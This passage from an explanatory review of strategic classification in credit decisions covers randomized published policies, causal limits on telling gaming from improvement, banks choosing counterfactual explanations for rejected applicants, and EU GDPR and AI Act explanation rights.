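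The 2020 version of the preprint claims that this happens in polynomial time. The abstract of the 2024 journal version makes nearly the same claims but drops that one, saying only that the algorithm converges to locally optimal policies. The abstract doesn't explain the change, though a counting error in the preprint's proof would justify it. If each of m feature values can take one of L probabilities, there are Lᵐ possible policies, but the proof counts mᴸ. For 20 feature values and three probabilities, that is 8,000 instead of about 3.5 billion. The proof therefore shows that the algorithm terminates, but not that it does so in polynomial time.

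### Synthetic applicants and credit card data

In the synthetic tests, the researchers drew repayment probabilities at random between 0 and 1, set γ at 0.3 and repeated each experiment ten times. The policy that ignored reactions did poorly throughout. With monotonic, additive costs, dynamic programming closely matched an exhaustive search wherever that was feasible, beat the iterative algorithm and rarely needed more than two rounds.

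With general costs, the iterative algorithm tied for the best results with a plain threshold rule, which uses the best single cut-off once people's reactions are taken into account. This weakens the case for the more elaborate policies, because in these tests a bank could get most of the available benefit by moving its cut-off, without using a lottery or having to explain why a better applicant got worse odds.

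The iterative algorithm has a clearer advantage on the credit card data. The data cover 30,000 card holders, with default in the next month as the outcome. Age group, marital status and education are fixed, while people can change features such as recent bills and payments. Records of overdue payments can only get worse. The researchers grouped similar financial profiles into 100 clusters. Combining the clusters with the fixed features gave 3,200 feature values, and the researchers used a logistic regression to estimate the repayment probability for each. They set γ at 0.85 so that a policy that ignored people's reactions would accept half the population.

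The researchers calculated the cost of a change from percentiles. For each changeable feature, they measured how far the person would move in the ranking of all card holders, then multiplied the largest of these shifts by a difficulty factor α. If α is 2 and someone raises their payments from the 40th to the 70th percentile while changing everything else by less, the cost is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Moving 30 percentile points in every feature would have the same cost, which seems too low.

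The iterative policy earned more than both the best threshold rule and the policy that ignored people's reactions, and it did so at more than one value of α. Profit rose as changes became easier. Because people cannot change their age or education, the algorithm could split the population into groups and solve each one separately, which made it faster than the threshold search when changes were hard to make.

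The experiment simulated card holders' responses rather than observing them. The researchers calculated how each person's features would change, then assigned that person the repayment probability estimated for the new features. The data include only people who already had a card, so the estimates also have the selective-labels problem.

### Whether effort changes the outcome

A person who takes a course and earns more may well repay more reliably. But opening a new credit card may raise someone's credit score for a while without making them any more able to repay, as Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues note in *Sequential Strategic Screening* (2023). The standard model of this second kind of behavior comes from *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Moritz Hardt and co-authors. It is also a game in which the decision maker moves first, but people change only their features, and the decision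 maker aims to classify them correctly despite those changes.

The choice between these assumptions can reverse the ranking of policies. Return to the original three groups and let everyone react exactly as before, but with each person keeping their old repayment probability:

| Policy | Profit if effort raises repayment | Profit if only features change |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 0.48 | 0.48 |
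| Accept groups one and two | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Accept group one, and group two with probability 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.435 |

If effort delivers more than three fifths of the promised rise in repayment, the lottery beats both accepting everyone and the simple rule of accepting the first two groups. Between a fifth and three fifths, it still beats accepting everyone but does worse than the simple rule. Below a fifth, it is the worst of the three policies.

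Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, explain why a bank cannot calculate this fraction from its records alone. They give the example of a software company that favors applicants with many open-source contributions. This improves the applicants if contributing makes people better engineers, but adds only contributions, not skill, if good engineers simply tend to contribute more. The same data can fit both explanations. The paper defines improvement as the average change a decision rule causes in the true outcome, and calls a rule that produces no improvement an incentive for gaming.

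They then prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that lead to improvement can also work out cause and effect. When two variables are known to be directly linked and people can change only the first, a rule that makes them improve the second exists only if the first causes the second. If there is no such rule, the second causes the first. Under mild conditions, repeating this test for every linked pair recovers the direction of all the links, which is generally impossible using only data from passive observation.

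Miller and colleagues name the 2019 version of the paper on published policies and apply the argument to it. That version explicitly assumes that P(y=1|x) stays the same when people change x, which is a causal claim. Its assumption of monotonic costs is also causal, because a bank cannot say that changes which raise repayment cost more without knowing which changes raise repayment. The bank therefore needs causal evidence before it can use the method, and the 2019 version does not supply any. This does not refute the method, and Miller and colleagues do not present their theorems as proof that the task is impossible.

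The bank also cannot solve the problem just by dropping every feature that does not cause repayment. In another of their examples, a rule uses only a symptom of the outcome, but people still improve because changing the cause and the symptom together is easier for them than changing the symptom alone.

### Telling gaming from improvement

Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, keep the fixed-outcome assumption and ask what a cautious decision maker should do. Suppose a score of 60 is the right cut-off when nobody reacts, and people can profitably add up to 10 points. A cut-off of 70 then cancels out the gaming, because exactly those who started at 60 or more can reach it. If effort also raises the true outcome, the cut-off with the fewest errors lies between 60 and 70. The researchers prove that the gaming-proof cut-off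 (70 here) still makes no more errors than the naive one (60) in this case. It is also the best rule when all effort is gaming, so a bank that is unsure whether effort raises the true outcome can prefer it to the naive cut-off. This result weights wrongful acceptances and wrongful refusals equally, so it does not directly apply to a bank with a break-even rate of 0.1 or 0.85.

In their experiments on US census income data, Shrivastava and colleagues generated people's new outcomes from estimated probabilities at their new features. In response to the rule designed for improvement, 2,640 people changed their features, and 2,310 of them improved. These counts show what follows if the assumption holds, but they aren't evidence that it does.

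In other models, people can choose between gaming and improving. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), a firm that expects people to react sets a higher threshold than one that does not. Unqualified people then game less, although qualified people game more. Where improvement is feasible, the higher threshold encourages everyone to improve, and improving becomes the only way for unqualified people to get accepted. In *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), the decision maker chooses which criteria to count so that the easiest way to qualify leads to many good loans and few bad ones. That seems more practical than a finely tuned lottery, but the lender still has to know which actions are improvements.

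Evidence from real institutions is more limited. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) uses causal effect estimation to look for upcoding in US Medicare, where providers record more or costlier diagnoses than patients' conditions justify. It ranks states by how much gaming it detects. Four of the five state characteristics most strongly associated with a high ranking reflected a larger presence of for-profit providers, which health researchers already suspected of driving upcoding. This agreement is encouraging, but the study is exploratory and has no confirmed count of false diagnoses to check the ranking against.

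## Choosing which explanations to give to rejected people

Even a bank that keeps its policy secret has to give rejected applicants some explanation, and they may act on it. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez argue that the bank should choose its explanations with those reactions in mind. They claim this would increase the bank's profit and make the rejected applicants better borrowers. The higher profit follows fairly directly from their model, but it is much less clear that applicants benefit, because the bank decides what each of them is told.

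### One explanation per person

Each rejected applicant receives a single counterfactual explanation, and the bank is certain to accept anyone who follows it. The authors compare this to car insurers' online simulators, which tell customers whether they qualify for a deal and could show those who don't a profile that would. The applicant doesn't know the rest of the policy or what the bank tells anyone else, so they can only make the suggested change or stay as they are. For an applicant the bank would otherwise be certain to reject, the best response is to make the change if its cost is at most 1.

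Let S be the set of explanations the bank is willing to use. For an applicant with features x, the bank considers every member of S that this person could reach at a cost of 1 or less, and offers the one with the highest repayment probability:

E(x) = argmax P(y=1|x′), over all x′ in S with c(x, x′) ≤ 1

As in the paper on published policies, repayment probabilities stay fixed when people change their features.

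The set of explanations, S, can have at most k members. The paper presents this limit as a balance between transparency and trade secrets, since with unlimited explanations someone could submit invented profiles and reconstruct the whole policy. The protection is only partial, because a simulator that tells customers whether they qualify reveals a little of the policy with every query, whatever the value of k.

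### Finding a good set

Choosing the best k explanations for a given policy is NP-hard. The proof uses Set Cover, the standard hard problem of deciding whether k sets from a collection can together contain every item on a list. It represents each item as a group of rejected applicants on whom the bank would only break even, and each set as a profile that the bank accepts and that guarantees repayment. The cost of moving from a group to a profile is 0 if the set contains the item and 2 otherwise, which is too high for anyone to move. The bank earns the maximum profit of 1 − γ only if its k explanations reach every group, which is possible only if k sets cover every item.

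Fortunately, the problem has diminishing returns, or submodularity. If S is contained in a larger set T, adding an explanation x to S raises profit by at least as much as adding it to T:

f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {x}) − f(T)

Adding explanations has diminishing returns for the bank's profit, f, because a new explanation adds less profit from people who already have a good one within reach. Under a fixed policy, an extra explanation never lowers profit, since the bank can choose not to give it to anyone.

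This makes a greedy method effective: start with no explanations and keep adding whichever one raises profit most. Suppose γ is 0.7 and k is 2, and three rejected groups hold 30%, 30% and 20% of all applicants. The bank has three explanations to choose from:

| Explanation | Repayment probability | Groups that can reach it | Profit if added first | Profit if added after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 and 2 | 0.12 | – |
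| B | 0.9 | 2 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.95 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A comes first because it moves 60% of applicants to a profile worth 0.2 each. Group 2 then no longer needs B, so B would add only 0.04, from group 3. C would add 0.05 from the same group, so it comes second. The total gain is 0.17, the most that any two of these explanations can achieve.

The greedy method can also miss the best set. For example, there might be four rejected groups, each with 20% of applicants. Groups 2 and 3 can reach an explanation at 0.92, while groups 1 and 2 can reach one at 0.9, and groups 3 and 4 another at 0.9. The greedy method starts with the explanation at 0.92, which adds 0.088, and ends with a total of 0.128. With the two explanations at 0.9, all four groups could have reached one, and the total would have been 0.16. A classic theorem shows that the greedy method always achieves at least 1 −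 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum. Its running time grows with k times the square of the number of feature values, so 20 explanations and 400 feature values take a few million steps.

### Refusing profitable applicants so that they improve

So far the bank has kept its ordinary cut-off and chosen only the explanations. It can earn more by choosing the policy as well. Once it has chosen S, its best policy is to accept every profile in S, along with any other profitable applicant who cannot reach a better profile in S at a cost of 1 or less, and to refuse everyone else.

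Unlike the published policies, this policy does not need to make decisions at random. People never learn how the bank treats groups other than their own, so the bank can set each group's acceptance probability separately, as it could when nobody reacted.

But the policy refuses some people who are already creditworthy. In an example from Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, γ is 0.1, and 10% of applicants always repay, 80% repay with probability 0.5 and 10% with probability 0.4. All are profitable, and accepting everyone earns 0.44. If the bank instead accepts only the top group and gives its profile as the one explanation, moving to that profile costs the middle group 0.3 and the bottom group 0.4, so everybody moves and profit rises to 0.9.

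Adding the middle group's profile as a second explanation would cut profit to 0.5. An explanation commits the decision maker to accepting anyone with those features, so the middle group would have no reason to move. Because adding an explanation can now lower profit, the plain greedy method loses its guarantee. The paper instead uses a randomized version, which picks at random from the k most profitable additions at each step. On average, this version earns at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the maximum profit.

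That is a weak guarantee. In the example, 37% of 0.9 is 0.33, which is less than the bank would earn by accepting everyone and explaining nothing. The algorithm cannot do that badly, because it can also choose dummy explanations that have no effect, so it never has to pick one that lowers profit.

### Tests on loan and credit card data

The larger of the two datasets covers about 1.27 million loans that the US platform LendingClub granted between 2007 and 2018. The researchers treated all five features as changeable, namely loan amount, length of employment, debt relative to income, FICO score and annual income. They grouped the borrowers into 400 feature values. The other dataset is the credit card data from the work on published policies, with 3,200 feature values and the same percentile-based costs. The bank could use 20 explanations for the loans and 160 for the cards, which is 5% of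 the number of feature values in each dataset.

The researchers compared their two algorithms with three baselines, all of which used the ordinary cut-off:

- no explanations at all
- explanations chosen to keep people's average cost of change low
- explanations chosen so that as many rejected people as possible could reach one

Both algorithms consistently earned more than all three, and the advantage of also choosing the policy grew as changes became easier. This advantage was clearest in the card data, where most people's repayment probability did not rise when the bank chose only the explanations, because they could not change some of their features, but a large share of people improved when it also chose the policy.

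The size of these gains depends on an artificial break-even rate. The researchers again set this rate, γ, so that the ordinary cut-off would accept half the population, which made it 0.97 for the loans. At that rate, a default would cost about 32 times what a repaid loan earns, and getting a rejected person to improve could add at most 0.03 under the ordinary cut-off.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez also tested what happens when applicants talk to each other. With some probability, each person saw a second explanation, drawn at random from the bank's set, and followed whichever suited them better. The joint method kept a significant advantage even when this probability was high. A website that collected every explanation would be a harder test, because each visitor could look for the one easiest to act on.

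In another test, with 32 explanations for the card data, the greedy method favored people between 25 and 59. It left those over 60 without a way to improve, because advice written for a 40-year-old is useless to a 65-year-old. Reserving explanations for each age group, for instance eight for each of the four, spread the improvement more evenly, but the greedy method then guarantees only half of the maximum profit instead of 63%.

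As in the tests of published policies, the researchers simulated all the reactions. Both datasets cover only people who had received credit, so the "rejected" half of the population consists of borrowers whom a real lender accepted. The data exclude the people LendingClub turned down, who would have the most use for an explanation.

The paper suggests that its results may persuade decision makers to be more open, because transparency raises profit. Its tests on real data do not quite support this, because no baseline has the bank publish its full policy. The tests show that a bank gains by giving each person one well-chosen explanation, compared with giving none or choosing explanations with other aims.

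### Who gains from the extra effort

Suppose γ is 0.7, a loan is worth 1 to a rejected applicant, and the applicant could reach either of two acceptable profiles. The first has a repayment probability of 0.80 and takes 0.2 in effort to reach. The second has a probability of 0.81 and takes 0.9. The bank tells the applicant about only the second, because lending to someone with that profile is worth 0.11 to the bank instead of 0.10. The applicant makes the change, since the effort is still less than the value of the loan, and ends up with a net benefit of 0.1 instead of 0.8. If the bank had published its policy, the applicant would have found the first profile without help.

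One NeurIPS reviewer of Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez's paper objected to this kind of trade and called the model "inherently extractive". The reviewer asked whether overall social welfare rises and whether anyone ends up worse off than under the ordinary policy, and proposed a comparison with a world in which applicants know the repayment probabilities and choose their own level of risk. Among the weaknesses listed in the meta-review were the paper's exclusive focus on the decision maker's utility and its assumption that the decision maker knows the true probabilities.

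Whether anyone loses, as the reviewer asked, depends on whether the bank changes its policy. If it keeps the ordinary cut-off, a rejected person can ignore the advice, so by the model's measure nobody does worse than with a plain refusal. The only dispute is then over how to divide the gain. If the bank also changes the policy, some people do lose. In the example with γ at 0.1, everyone could have had a loan at no cost. Under the joint policy, 80% of applicants incur a cost of 0.3 for the same loan and another 10% incur a cost of 0.4, while the bank's profit doubles.

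The researchers reply that a more demanding explanation leads to greater self-improvement, which is "likely to result in a superior long-term well-being", and that the applicant would be willing to follow either explanation. Their appendix describes one card holder, an unmarried student under 25 whose repayment probability is 0.84, when the bank requires 0.85. Under the minimum-cost explanation, she would cut her latest bill by about $150 and her months of high spending from four in six to two, which would lower her risk of default from 16% to 13%. Under the bank's preferred explanation, she would cut the bill by about $400 and have only one month of high spending, which would lower the risk to 11%.

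This may well be good advice. The model leaves out the harm that a default does to the borrower, so measuring her welfare only by effort and acceptance makes the bank look worse than it should. But either change would have got her the card, and she is never told that the easier one exists. Her willingness to make the larger change shows that she prefers it to losing her credit, but she might still have preferred the smaller one. In the paper's other evidence, a test on synthetic data, people made more effort under the paper's methods than under the minimum-cost ones, as the reviewer would have predicted, and the test doesn't measure any gain in well-being that might make up for it.

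The reviewer has the stronger argument, although the worst cases would be easy to avoid. If the bank subtracted 2% of the applicant's cost from its profit when choosing what to offer, it would pick the profile at 0.80 over the one at 0.81. The problem would still have diminishing returns under a fixed policy, so the greedy method would work as before.

### Explanations that do not harm the people who get them

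Later work has looked for explanations that protect the recipient. *Strategic Learning with Local Explanations as Feedback* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2025) considers an insurer that explains its prices without disclosing its pricing model. (Krikamol Muandet co-wrote both this paper and the selective-labels paper.) The paper calls a customer's response non-harmful if it leaves the customer at least as well off as they would be if they did nothing, counting both the true premium and the cost of the change.

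Many common explanations fail this test. An insurer might describe its model with a simpler formula that is accurate only near the customer's current profile. If the formula predicts a saving of €300 for a change that costs €200, but the real saving is €100, a customer who makes the change loses €100. Vo and colleagues prove that for a formula to be safe whatever a customer's costs, it must never overstate the saving from any change that would really lower the premium. In a simulation with 100 customers, a standard approximation of this type made 49% of them worse off.

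An explanation that recommends one specific change and states the exact premium that would follow cannot mislead in this way, because customers can compare the saving with their own cost of making the change and decline. In the simulation, these explanations left nobody worse off, even though the researchers picked the recommendations at random. They also prove that such recommendations can produce any non-harmful response that another explanation could. The proof assumes that people with the same features react alike to the same explanation. To make this assumption more realistic, they suggest that the company ask customers which changes are feasible and how much they would invest.

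The explanations of Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez belong to this safe class, which shows how weak the no-harm standard is. An applicant who spends 0.9 in effort on a loan that was available for 0.2 has not been harmed, because the remaining 0.1 is better than nothing. The standard also allows a bank to tighten its policy to make good borrowers work for their loans, since it compares their position before and after they respond to the new policy. A bank that asks people how much effort they would invest could use the answers to find the most demanding change each of them would accept.

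### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) clarified that right in February 2025, in a case where an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

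A single target profile would probably not satisfy this duty by itself, since it shows what to change but not how the bank used the applicant's data. The Court also wants people to be able to challenge the decision. If the bank refused a creditworthy applicant to make them improve, they would have good reason to challenge the refusal, but they could not learn from the explanation that they were already creditworthy.

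The judgment also affects the limit k. In the model, the bank decides how much it can reveal without giving away trade secrets. Under the GDPR, a company that wants to withhold information to protect trade secrets must show that information to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The CJEU added that national law may not impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

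The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a separate right under the EU's AI Act. People can ask an organization that uses certain high-risk AI systems for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The trade association Leaseurope notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it probably matters most when a bank employee decides with the help of a model's output. Article 86 does not mention trade secrets, but it allows for exceptions and restrictions in other EU or national law.

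It is unclear whether applicants can use this right yet. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed parts of it and does not list Article 86 among them, but it postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. A bank could argue that no system meets the definition Article 86 depends on until then. Systems already on the market by that date fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for those meant for public authorities. A private bank that keeps its old scoring model unchanged may therefore owe applicants only what the GDPR requires.
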